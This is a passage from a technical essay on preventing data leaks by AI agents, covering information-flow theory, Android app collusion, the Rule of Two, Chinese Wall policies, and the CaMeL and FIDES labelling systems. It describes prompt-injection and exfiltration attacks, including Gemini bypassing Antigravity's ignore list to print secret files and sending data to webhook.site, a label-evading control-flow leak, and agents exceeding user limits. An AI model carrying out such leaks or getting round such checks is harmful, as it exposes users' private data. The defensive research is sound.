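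Goguen and Meseguer argued that organisations have different security needs, so they left the choice of policy to the people who use a system. They separated the policy, which states who must not affect whom, from the system that has to satisfy it. They proposed finding out what a community needs, stating it formally, modelling the system, and then proving that the model meets the requirement. Only the proof is purely mathematical, so someone at Ruth's company would still have to decide who may know about Leeds, and when.

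They also excluded what they called the aggregation problem, in which someone infers a secret from information they are allowed to have. The job search that a manager could infer from an expense report is a leak of this kind.

Language models add another difficulty because the same input can produce different outputs. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, notes that the original definition doesn't apply directly to systems whose behaviour isn't fully determined by their input. Some later definitions compare the sets of possible outputs. But suppose an agent mentions a closure in 90% of invitations when it has read about one, and in 0.1% as a guess when it hasn't. The same outputs are possible in both cases, so the agent could satisfy such a definition, yet an invitation that mentions a closure would give Owen strong evidence that the agent had read about one.

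### When secure systems are connected

McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that systems that each satisfy non-interference alone can violate it when combined. A company therefore can't certify each agent and connector separately and assume they are safe to connect freely. Guttman and Rowe (2015), in *A Cut Principle for Information Flow*, credit McCullough with first asking whether properties of this kind survive when systems are combined.

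A simple encryption device shows how a connection can undo a privacy guarantee. It takes two secret bits and generates a random bit. It publishes a 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1, and a 0 otherwise. It also sends the random bit to a private output for authorised readers. Anyone who sees only the published bit learns nothing about the secret bits, because the random bit makes 0 and 1 equally likely whatever the secret bits are.

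Now connect the private output to the second secret input. Nothing private has gone to an unauthorised reader, since both ends of the connection are on the secret side. But the random bit now enters the calculation twice and cancels itself out:

| First secret bit | Random bit | Published, with the second input at 0 | Published, with the random bit fed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
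| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last column, the published bit always equals the first secret bit. The device works as it did before, and an inspector who tested it alone would again find it secure.

Connecting secure systems causes problems mainly when there is feedback between them. In 1995, Zakinthinos and Lee proved McCullough's conjecture that non-interference still holds when systems are connected without feedback. McLean obtained similar results for a wider family of properties, which generally still hold when one system passes its output to the next but not when output also flows back. Agents rely heavily on feedback, because each tool's result returns to the model and influences its next call.

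Some guarantees still hold when components are combined. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, describes a property, restrictiveness, that holds for a combined system whenever it holds for the parts. Zakinthinos and Lee found a way to connect systems that preserves non-interference despite feedback. A certificate for one component can therefore be useful evidence about the whole system, if it covers a property that the company's planned connections preserve.

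Several practical programming tools, including Jif and JSFlow, enforce a version of non-interference that does not guarantee security when programs are combined. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld showed that two programs that each satisfy this version can form an insecure system when they run side by side.

Guttman and Rowe prove a more encouraging result for systems whose connections are known. They treat a system as a map of locations joined by one-way channels, and consider a set of channels that all information must cross to get from a source to an observer. If those channels disclose nothing about the source, no information about it can reach the observer, whatever lies beyond them. They prove the same for partial disclosure, so if the channels reveal only that Ruth is busy at ten, an outsider can't learn more about her appointment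 from them.

A company could use this result by sending everything its agents write to outsiders through one gateway and checking it there. It would not have to analyse Owen's calendar, his email or anything else behind the gateway. The guarantee would hold only if the gateway covered every outgoing channel, including the images in a displayed answer and the choice of which link to open.

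## Forbidding combinations, from Android to the Rule of Two

If reviewing permissions one at a time can't show that an agent is safe, the simplest fix is to list the dangerous combinations and refuse any software that has one. Researchers tried this on Android phones more than a decade before people began connecting language models to their email.

### Kirin: nine rules for phone apps

In 2009, an Android app listed the permissions it wanted, and the user could accept the whole list or go without the app. Enck, Ongtang and McDaniel (2009), in *On Lightweight Mobile Phone Application Certification*, added a check called Kirin, which compared the list with nine rules before installation. One rule refused any app that asked for all of these:

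- reading the phone's state, which reveals when a call begins
- recording audio
- using the internet

An app with these permissions could record every call and send it to a stranger. A voice-search app that requested only audio and internet access would pass.

Kirin checked only an app's permission list, not its code, so it was fast enough to run on a phone. Enck and colleagues tried it on 311 of the most popular apps, and ten broke a rule. They judged that five of these did something dangerous and that the other five had a reasonable need for the permissions they requested.

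Half of the refusals were therefore mistakes, but these mistakes affected only 1.6% of the apps, which is tolerable for an extra check. Popular apps probably included little malware, so the test was a better measure of how often Kirin refuses legitimate apps than of how well it catches malware. Kirin would wrongly refuse more apps now, because many apps for internet calls have good reasons to hold all three permissions in the sample rule.

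### Soundcomber splits the permissions between two apps

Kirin checked each app separately. Schlegel, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *Soundcomber*, built a malicious app that took advantage of this. It could pose as a voice dialler or a memo recorder, so its request for the microphone looked natural, and it didn't ask for internet access. It stole card numbers in four steps:

1. When the user makes a call, Soundcomber records it and runs speech recognition on the greeting to work out which company has answered.
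2. It looks up that company's phone menu in a stored profile. At one bank, callers pressed 2, 2 and 1 before entering a card number.
3. It finds those digits in the recording, spoken or typed, and keeps the 16 that follow.
4. It passes them to a second app, Deliverer, which has internet access but no microphone. Deliverer sends them to the attacker.

Neither app breaks Kirin's rule. The attacker has to get both onto the phone, but Soundcomber could advertise Deliverer or present it as a "necessary helper application".

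Blocking messages between the two apps would not have been enough either. Schlegel and colleagues found several ways for one app to signal to another through the phone itself:

| Channel | How Soundcomber sends a signal | Bits per second | Time to send a card number |
|---|---|---|---|
| File locks | Locks a shared file or leaves it unlocked | 685 | 0.1 seconds |
| Volume | Sets the volume to one of eight levels | 150 | 0.4 seconds |
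| Vibration | Changes the vibration setting | 87 | 0.6 seconds |
| Screen | Wakes the screen too briefly for it to light up | 5 | 11 seconds |

The first is essentially the channel Lampson described in 1973. Soundcomber could also send out the card number without a second app, by having the phone's browser open a web address that ended in the number. Schlegel and colleagues wrote that Android restricted each app but "not the relations between applications".

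Their own defence stopped every app from recording while the user was calling a number on a protected list, such as a card company's. It didn't forbid any combination of permissions. A memo recorder would work normally outside those calls, but someone would have to keep the list up to date.

### Checking apps together

Applying Kirin's rules to the pooled permissions of all the apps on a phone would flag almost every phone, because almost all have one app that uses the microphone and another that uses the internet. Researchers instead looked for evidence that particular apps could pass something to each other.

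*COVERT* (Bagheri, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2015) extracts a formal model of each app from its code and uses a logic tool to check whether a given group of apps is safe to install together. In the main example, an app without permission to make calls sends a second app a request to call a premium-rate number. The second app has the permission and doesn't check which app sent the request, much like Hardy's compiler. A test on more than 500 real apps found vulnerabilities in groups that included some of the most popular ones.

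The problem with COVERT was false alarms. In a later benchmark, described in slides for *Collusive Data Leak and More*, only 3.3% of its alerts were correct, and it found 45.8% of what it should have. The slides come from the makers of DIALDroid, a rival tool that scored 100% and 91.2% on the same two measures.

Rules about combinations did badly when tested on pairs of communicating apps. In *On the Need of Precise Inter-App ICC Classification*, Elish, Yao and Ryder tested the rules of an earlier system, XManDroid, on 20 pairs of apps they considered harmless, and the rules flagged 11 of them. The sample was small, and the apps were considered harmless because they had passed malware scanners, most of which examined only one app at a time. Still, false alarms are to be expected, since Elish and colleagues found that 84.4% of 2,644 ordinary apps passed requests or data to other apps, as a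 restaurant guide does when it opens a map.

Liu, Cai and colleagues, in *MR-Droid*, attempted this for a whole app market. They analysed 11,996 popular apps and found 12,986,254 pairs with at least one possible link, which took 15 servers about 25 hours. They then ranked the pairs by how likely the apps were to be colluding, using signs such as whether a link carried data or gave one app the benefit of another's permission. Finally, they inspected some of the pairs by hand:

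| Rated risk of collusion | Pairs | Pairs inspected | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Medium | 169 | 169 | 14 |
| Low | 12,986,079 | 10 | 0 |

The top rating was reliable, but 92% of the medium-risk pairs were false alarms. The low-risk group is harder to judge from ten inspections. If one in 1,000 of its pairs were colluding, the group would contain about 13,000 colluding pairs, and ten random checks would almost certainly find none of them.

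Not every confirmed case was harmful. Liu and colleagues observed that colluding apps usually came from the same developer. A book reader with more than ten million installations used a companion app to scan the local network, which it had no permission to do itself. The companion's name suggests that it was looking for book catalogues, so users may well have wanted this. It is much harder to defend another developer's document-sharing app, which passed the user's name, email address and password to its sister app without telling the user.

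In MR-Droid, Liu and colleagues also examined only pairs of apps and left larger groups for future work. The apps they studied could form about 288 billion groups of three.

Other studies made the problem look more manageable. According to *Android Inter-App Communication Threats, Solutions, and Challenges* (2018), Octeau and colleagues estimated that more than 95% of potential links between apps had less than a 1% chance of being real. Bosu, Liu and colleagues (2017) used DIALDroid to analyse 110,150 apps, and traced 23,495 colluding pairs on Google Play to only 54 apps. A market could therefore deal with those 54 apps instead of writing thousands of rules. Counts of risky pairs among agent skills may be inflated in the same way, if a few skills account for many of those pairs.

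### What Android adopted

Android adopted finer control over individual permissions. Since version 6.0, released in 2015, apps have had to ask for sensitive permissions while running, and users can refuse one without losing the app. Version 9 stopped apps in the background from using the microphone unless they showed a notification. Like the defence against Soundcomber, this restriction depends on what is happening at the time.

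Android did not adopt Kirin's kind of rule. An app can still hold all three permissions in the sample rule if the user agrees. Android also grants internet access without asking, so users never see the part of the combination that lets the app send data out.

Agents worsen the problem that Soundcomber exposed. Two phone apps need some way to communicate, which a researcher can look for in their code, but an agent's tools don't, because the model reads the result of one call and writes the next. Wang and colleagues modelled their count of risky skill pairs on COVERT and MR-Droid. They add that Android handles messages between apps by fixed rules, while an agent's behaviour varies with the model and the prompt. A rule for agents therefore has to cover everything the agent can combine in one session.

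### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison proposed such a rule in June 2025. He advised users never to let one agent combine private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, a combination he called the "lethal trifecta". He addressed users because they choose which tools to connect, and a company that closes a leak in its own product still can't protect someone who combines its tools with others.

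Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published on 31 October 2025, turned the idea into a design rule. It lets an agent have at most two of three properties within a session. An agent that needs all three must either start a new session, with the model's input cleared, or work under supervision, which means human approval "or another reliable means of validation". The name comes from a rule about code that handles untrusted input in Chromium, Google's open-source browser project.

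The two lists are similar but not identical:

| | Willison's trifecta | Meta's Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "Exposure to untrusted content" | [A] "process untrustworthy inputs" |
| Access | "Access to your private data" | [B] "access to sensitive systems or private data" |
| Effect | Ability to "externally communicate in a way that could be used to steal your data" | [C] "change state or communicate externally" |

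Willison's trifecta covers data theft, while Meta's rule also covers damage. When a calendar invitation made Gemini open the windows in someone's home, the attack leaked no private data, so it falls outside the trifecta. Under Meta's rule, the invitation is an untrustworthy input, the home is a sensitive system, and opening a window changes its state.

### Ruth's assistant has all three properties

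Ruth gave her assistant only two permissions, reading email and creating calendar events, but together they have all three properties and so exceed the limit. Reading her inbox accounts for two of them, because the inbox contains private messages and anyone who knows her address can add to it. Creating an event with a guest is the third, because the invitation can carry information out. Any agent that reads an ordinary inbox has all three properties if it also has a way to send information out.

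Meta works through a similar case, an imaginary "Email-Bot" that reads and answers a user's mail, and describes three ways to bring it within the rule. Applied to Ruth's assistant, they give different results for an attack by email and for the leak of the Leeds closure:

| What Ruth's company gives up | How | Stops an attacker's email? | Stops the Leeds leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [A] Untrustworthy inputs | The agent reads only messages from trusted senders | Yes, unless a trusted sender passes on the attacker's text | No |
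| [B] Private data | The agent can't read her mailbox or calendar | Yes, because there is nothing private to steal | Yes |
| [C] Unsupervised effects | Ruth approves each invitation | Yes, if she notices something wrong | Yes, if she notices the sentence about Leeds |

Limiting whose messages the agent could read would have made Ruth's invitation worse. The secret came from the finance director, whom any list of trusted senders would include. The harmless fact that the contract runs until June came from Owen, an outsider. An agent that read only colleagues' messages could have told Owen about the closure and left out the contract date.

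A scheduling agent can still break the rule after its access to email is removed. A calendar holds private meetings, and strangers can send invitations to it, so an agent that reads a calendar and creates events has all three properties, as Miggo's attack on Gemini showed. The email-free scheduling agent that Nylas recommends would also have all three, unless someone filters the invitations or approves the events.

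### Harm with only two properties

Meta's rule, described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), first appeared with a diagram that labelled every overlap of two properties "Safe". In a blog post that November, Willison objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that property [B] covers any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without [B] should be able to act only somewhere like a sealed test environment. Meta later changed the label to "lower risk".

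This reply deals with the objection, but it makes property [B] very broad. A bot that answers questions on a company's public web page may have no private data, yet an attacker could get it to insult customers in the company's name. The rule covers the bot only if the company's page counts as a "sensitive system". Meta says the rule does not address less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer.

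A larger gap is that the rule doesn't prevent leaks that involve no untrusted content. Ruth's agent could have leaked the closure after reading only a trusted colleague's message. The agent that posted a chief executive's bank balances in Slack needed only access to private data and a way to post it. Both would satisfy the rule because they need only two of the three properties. Meta also acknowledges this gap, saying that the rule is insufficient against agents' mistakes and excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege. That limit is fair for a defence against prompt injection, but a company that treats the rule as a general test for leaks will approve agents like these.

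It can also be hard to tell which properties an agent has. Before EchoLeak, a reviewer could easily have decided that Microsoft 365 Copilot lacked [C]. Meta's example of a travel assistant depends on a similar judgement. To keep the assistant within the rule, Meta would have a human confirm every booking and would limit web requests to addresses from trusted sources, so the agent can't construct its own. Ayush Paul's attack got past a similar restriction on Claude.

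Restrictions can fail in more ordinary ways. Willison describes an attack that PromptArmor demonstrated in November 2025 on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Two of its default settings should have helped:

- Antigravity refused to open files on a project's ignore list, which often include passwords. Gemini ran a command that printed the file instead.
- Its browser could visit only approved sites. The default list included webhook.site, where anyone can set up an address and read whatever arrives there.

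A reviewer who trusted those settings might have concluded that the agent had neither [B] nor [C]. It had both.

### Data carried between sessions

Meta's rule applies to a session, and a new session clears the model's input. But agents also keep notes, files and memories, and these survive. Suppose Ruth's company splits the work to comply with the rule:

1. In the first session, the agent reads her inbox and saves a summary for her. It can't contact anyone, so it has [A] and [B].
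2. In the second, it reads the summary and sends invitations. It never opens the inbox, so it appears to have only [B] and [C].

If a stranger's email contained instructions, the agent might copy them into the summary. The second session would then contain untrusted content that looks like Ruth's own notes. The finance director's secret can also reach the second session through the summary, even without an attacker.

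The rule can cover this case if the company counts the summary as an untrustworthy input because untrustworthy text went into it. That requires recording where each file's contents came from. Meta suggests something similar for an internal coding agent, which would filter what it reads by author. Human reviewers would correct the filter's false alarms.

### What supervision costs

The Rule of Two restricts only one of the eight possible combinations of its three properties, the one that includes all three. But many of the assistants that people want have all three. Email-Bot, for example, reads strangers' messages, has access to the user's private data and sends replies. Meta allows such products under supervision, but concedes that supervision suits some of them badly, such as a background process where asking for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. An assistant that answers routine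 mail overnight, for example, is of little use if every reply has to wait until morning for approval.

Human approval can also miss dangerous commands. In Anthropic's test, only 13.6% of developers refused a clearly dangerous command, while Claude Code's automatic approval mode would have blocked 89% of such commands. Anthropic made that mode the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans in August 2026. Meta had hoped for something similar and said it would research agents that oversee other agents.

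Willison accepts that automatic approval works better than constantly asking people, but doubts that it can stop every attack. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions include downloading some files before running the tests. Each command looks like ordinary development work, but the download tool is malicious and sends out all the data it can reach.

Meta intends the Rule of Two to apply only until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, suggested that Anthropic should have called its August results "defeating the lethal trifecta", because none of 720 injection attempts had succeeded. If those attempts were independent, that result would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. They covered only 72 scenarios, so the uncertainty is greater.

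Willison would consider even a small rate of successful attacks too high where private data is at stake. The Economist argued in September 2025 that AI engineers should build in redundancy, as Victorian engineers did because they couldn't trust their iron. Willison mostly agreed, but not about security, where the threat is an attacker searching for weak points rather than a random flaw in the material. If 1% of attacks work, an attacker will try to find one of them. Willison therefore prefers to remove one of the three properties, and usually finds external communication the easiest to give up.

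### The Chinese Wall policy

Meta also describes a more flexible version that lets the allowed properties change during a session. An agent could begin with access to the internet but not to anything private, then switch to reading internal systems if it permanently loses the ability to communicate. Ruth could have an agent research haulage prices on the web and then compare them with the company's contracts in a report that only she sees. An instruction planted on a web page might still distort the report, but it couldn't make the agent send the contracts anywhere.

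Brewer and Nash (1989) described a general rule of this kind in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*. They were formalising a practice in finance, where a consultant who has seen one bank's secrets must not go on to advise a competing bank. They sorted files by company, and companies into groups of competitors. A person may read a file if, for every file they have read before, at least one of these is true:

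- Both files belong to the same company.
- The two companies are in different groups.

A new consultant can therefore open any file. After reading about Bank A, the consultant can't read about Bank B but can still read about an oil company. Which bank is forbidden depends on which one the consultant reads about first.

Restricting what each person can read doesn't prevent leaks when people share files. Suppose one consultant works for Bank A and an oil company, and another works for Bank B and the same oil company. If the first copies Bank A's plans into the oil company's file, the second can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule that a person may write to a company's file only if they are allowed to read it and can't read any other company's information, except information disguised so that it doesn't identify the company. This rule is very strict, because a consultant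 who has read the files of two companies can't write to either.

Such a rule can serve Ruth better than a ban on her two permissions. Suppose it treats each outside correspondent as a separate "company" and internal mail as another. If the agent opens only the conversation with Owen, it can send him an invitation that mentions June. If it opens the finance director's message, it can no longer write to Owen. The agent has the same permissions in both sessions, but what it has read determines whether it can write to him. The rule would also have stopped the GitHub leak, much as Invariant Labs' limit of one repository per session would.

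The rule might block even a harmless invitation, because the agent's first step was to search the whole mailbox, and search results that showed part of the director's message would count as reading it. The rule also applies regardless of what a message contains. If the director had written only about the canteen menu, opening that message would still have stopped the agent from inviting Owen. An assistant that prepared a single report from several customers' messages could not send the report to any of those customers.

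Unlike a consultant, who can't forget what they have read, an agent can start again with an empty session, as long as it doesn't reload the old material from its notes or memory.

### Who enforces such rules in 2026

No major agent product or standard appears to enforce the Rule of Two, or a Chinese Wall policy, across everything a user connects. Some products restrict one property. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, for example, puts a fixed limit on external communication for people who turn it on.

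Wang and colleagues built a checker that is closer to Kirin. When a user installs a skill, it compares the capabilities of the whole installed set with the ten forbidden combinations. This takes less than a millisecond, so speed is no obstacle. But the checker detects only those ten combinations, and in the researchers' audit, fewer than one in five of the matches between pairs and combinations were valid. A user who saw that many false alarms would probably ignore them, and a registry that refused every flagged set would block many harmless ones.

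Official guidance has moved in the same direction but does not require a particular rule. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions an agent is authorised to take. It tells security teams to verify whom the agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted limits.

Meta suggested building the rule into the Model Context Protocol, with each tool declaring which of the three properties it involves. An application could then track the properties used in a session and ask for approval before allowing the third. The protocol's existing hints are a partial step towards this, but the application would miscount if a tool's declaration were wrong. For example, an application that relied on Google's hints for `create_event` would not have counted the invitation to Owen as external communication.

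## Tracking where data goes

Under a Chinese Wall rule, Ruth's agent can no longer invite Owen once it opens any message from the finance director, even one about the canteen menu. Information-flow control tries to be more precise by tracking the data itself. It gives each piece of data a flow label that records who may read it and whether its source is trusted, and every copy or summary keeps that label. Before a tool call runs, ordinary software checks the labels on the call's contents against the list of people who will see the result.

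Computer scientists have studied such labels since the 1970s. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL from Google DeepMind and FIDES from Microsoft, apply them to agents.

### How labels combine

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the labels that FIDES uses. A reader label lists the people who may see a text. If an agent combines two texts, only people who may read both may see the result. For example, if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of the two. A trust label marks text as trusted or untrusted, and anything made partly from untrusted text is untrusted.

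The check on outgoing data lets a call run only if every recipient of the text is allowed to read it. In set notation, this is R ⊆ S, where R is the set of recipients and S is the set of people allowed to read the text.

Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients. With that rule, Ruth's messages get these results:

| Text | Who may read it | Event that only Ruth can see | Event with Owen as a guest |
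|---|---|---|---|
| A note Ruth emailed to herself | Ruth | Allowed | Refused |
| The finance director's message about Leeds | Ruth, the director | Allowed | Refused |
| Owen's message about the contract | Ruth, Owen | Allowed | Allowed |
| A summary of the director's and Owen's messages | Ruth | Allowed | Refused |

The agent has the same permissions throughout, and nobody had to mark the director's message as confidential. Owen can receive the June date because he wrote it. The summary in the last row can go only to Ruth, because only she may read both messages.

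The software also has to know who can see an event. If Ruth's colleagues can open her calendar, they can read even an event without guests, so the director's message can't go there either. This check would have caught Miggo's attack on Gemini, which put a summary of private meetings into a calendar that others could see. If Ruth later adds Owen to an event about the closure, the call contains only his address, so the software must look up the label on the text already in the event.

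### CaMeL plans before it reads

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the emails or files. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
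2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When a step requires understanding outside text, the interpreter gives the text to a "quarantined" model that has no tools. The answer goes into a variable, whose contents the planning model never sees.
4. The interpreter labels each variable with its sources and permitted readers, and passes these labels on to anything derived from it.
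5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

For Ruth's request, the program might look like this:

```python
mail = search_threads("Owen haulage contract")
background = ask_quarantined_model("Write some background", mail)
create_event(
    summary="Haulage contract",
    start="Thursday 10:00",
    attendees=["owen@haulier.example"],
    description=background,
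)
```

An attacker's email can't add a guest, because the planning model wrote the guest list before any model read the email. The email can still influence what the quarantined model writes in `background`.

Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that separating the two models, as in Willison's original design, is not enough. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can alter the notes can substitute another address. The agent still follows the correct plan, but the document goes to the wrong person. In CaMeL, the address carries a label showing that it came from the notes, so the policy can block its use or require the user's confirmation.

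The labels also protect Ruth when there is no attacker. If `mail` includes the director's message, Owen is not a permitted reader of `background`, so the interpreter does not create the event.

### FIDES hides text until the agent needs it

Planning every step in advance is awkward when the next step depends on what an email says. FIDES keeps an agent's usual loop of calling tools and reading results. But if a result has a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

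The model can pass the variable to another tool, have a quarantined model answer a question about it, or open it. Opening it gives the whole conversation the stricter label, which can prevent later tool calls.

Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create an event if it finds one:

1. The agent fetches the emails, and FIDES hides them in a variable.
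2. A quarantined model answers yes or no to whether they contain a request.
3. The planning model opens only that answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and guests into another variable.
5. The planning model passes that variable to the calendar tool.

A yes-or-no answer is too short to contain an attacker's instructions, so a company might let the planner act on it. But the answer can still reveal a secret, such as whether Leeds is closing. Costa and colleagues didn't use these restricted answers in their experiments.

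FIDES could handle Ruth's mailbox better than a Chinese Wall rule. It can store each message in its own variable with its own label, so the agent could search the whole mailbox and still use only Owen's message in the invitation. The agent would have to choose the right variable, though. Costa and colleagues suggest designing planners to take labels into account so that they more often find a permitted way to complete a task.

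In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a developer toolkit (Microsoft, 2026). This version automatically carries labels through tool calls and checks them before a sensitive tool runs.

### Fewer successful attacks, fewer finished tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. The results are for GPT-4o. The attack counts exclude cases the researchers believed the benchmark had scored wrongly, and the averages weight the four settings equally.

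| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% | 0 |

Adding checks to an ordinary agent stopped every attack but halved the number of tasks it finished. FIDES's completion rate was about eight percentage points higher, but still 34 points below the unprotected agent's. Costa and colleagues also report a gap of only 6.3% when both agents used o1, a stronger model, but they measured it with the checks off. That figure therefore reflects how much the variables hinder the model and excludes the effect of the checks.

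The zeros depend on good labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

Several other teams have tested CaMeL. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran 16 of AgentDojo's banking tasks three times each with GPT-5.2. CaMeL finished 66.7% of them with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. It resisted every attack in the completed runs with policies on, but it also resisted 239 of 240 with them off, because planning before reading already removed most of the danger. The policies therefore added little protection against hijackers in this test. They matter more for a leak like Ruth's, where the agent follows the plan the user wanted.

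*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL resisted all 629 attacks but finished only 29 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. Some of that safety may come from CaMeL doing very little. In *MetaPermit*'s (2026) tests, CaMeL stayed safe but didn't finish the task in 5,581 attack cases, and it made at most two tool calls in 4,706 of them. Both papers propose rival systems, and *MetaPermit* ran CaMeL with a single model that often failed to write the complete program CaMeL needs. CaMeL would probably do better with a model and prompts chosen for it.

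Protection also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reported that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent for the median task. Planning uses especially large amounts of computing for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that the planning model produced about three times as much output as all the quarantined calls combined, because its plans had to cover every situation that might appear on the screen.

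### Leaks that get past the labels

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL could lose track of a secret when a program skips a step. Their example works roughly like this:

```python
rich = True
flag = True
if balance > 100000:
    flag = False
if flag:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("stranger@example.com", "Hello")
```

Suppose the balance is over 100,000. The program sets `flag` to false, and CaMeL labels `flag` as secret because its value depends on the balance. The program then skips the next block, so `rich` stays true and keeps its public label. The program sends the email, and the stranger learns from it that the balance is over 100,000. CaMeL would have blocked an email sent from inside the test of the balance.

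A planner is unlikely to write such a program for an ordinary request, but users sometimes ask for strange plans. One banking task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and CaMeL's planner wrote a loop to run whichever tool call the file named. With policies off, this gave control back to whoever wrote the file. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also lists trust in the user's initial prompt as a gap, along with side channels such as how long a program takes to run.

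Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents and used Lean, a proof checker, to verify that its labels satisfy a form of non-interference. Their agent, using GPT-5.2, finished 75% of the banking runs with its checks on. To make this possible, they let the planner approve particular uses of untrusted data before it sees any of that data.

Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs across three models. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent used the data as the user had asked, so a label that blocked the payment would also have blocked genuine bills from that file.

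FIDES controls the data inside an agent's calls, but someone who can see the order of those calls may still infer something from the agent's choices. Costa and colleagues decided that closing this gap would be too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything confidential could then do almost nothing that outsiders can observe.

### Checking whole plans and chains of agents

CaMeL checks each call as it comes up, so an agent may work for an hour before a policy blocks the last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program before it runs. It maps every path the program could take and searches for one that breaks a rule, such as disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. If it finds one, it sends that path to the planning model so the model can repair the plan.

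This check could show early that Ruth's program sends text from her mailbox to a guest, but not whether the text would come from Owen or the director, because the agent hasn't fetched any messages yet. CaMeLoT leaves checks that depend on particular readers to CaMeL.

Labels can also disappear between agents. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no data policies set. A coordinator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted instructions in the database:

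1. The database agent returned the instructions along with the records, without following them.
2. The coordinator treated both as untrusted and put a summary into its request to the notification agent.
3. The notification agent treats the coordinator as its user, so it trusted the whole request. It sent the Slack message and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending trusted instructions and untrusted data separately, with the labels attached to the data. Attacks in their benchmark succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the new method. Agents using the new method finished fewer tasks, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

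### Refusing the call that completes a combination

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system built for coding agents that uses both labels and the kind of forbidden combinations Kirin pioneered on phones. The system keeps a ledger of what each agent has done and which files it has touched. If one agent reads a password and then writes a note, the record of that read is attached to the note and to any other agent that reads it.

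Before each call, the software checks the call's effect together with those already in the ledger. It blocks the call if the effects would form a forbidden combination, such as reading sensitive data and then using the network. An authorised step can lift the restriction by removing the secret or approving its release.

The software can also split a plan among agents with narrower permissions. If Ruth asked for a private summary of her inbox and, separately, a meeting with Owen that needed no background, one agent could read the inbox and another could schedule the meeting. Splitting the plan wouldn't help with her actual request, because the scheduling agent would need the reading agent's notes, and the ledger would carry the restriction over with them.

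Hegelich and colleagues compared three kinds of check on multi-step coding tasks:

| Check | Attacks stopped | Harmless workflows blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Each call judged separately | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| One flag set after reading anything untrusted or sensitive | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Detailed labels and accumulated effects | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

In one attack that the separate checks missed, an agent encoded a secret in a notes file and another agent posted it to an approved website. The task's rules allowed every step. The single flag caught this attack, but it also stopped agents from fixing a bug after reading the bug report.

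The perfect score in the last row is encouraging, but 12 harmless workflows are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 26%. The same team designed both the system and the test. In a larger test of single calls, the software stopped 124 of 132 attacks, and it stopped all 132 only after the researchers added rules for attacks it had missed.

This design would also be too coarse for Ruth. It labels data as public or sensitive instead of listing who may read it, so if her whole mailbox counted as sensitive, the agent couldn't send Owen the date from his own email.

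*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) reports a smaller experiment comparing guards on a calendar task in which individually acceptable actions could together exceed what the user had agreed to. An agent running Qwen3-30B exceeded those limits in 22 of 60 runs without a guard and in 20 of 60 with a more cautious check on individual actions. A guard that considered the actions together reduced this to zero without blocking any harmless runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limits, even without a guard.

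### Who assigns the labels

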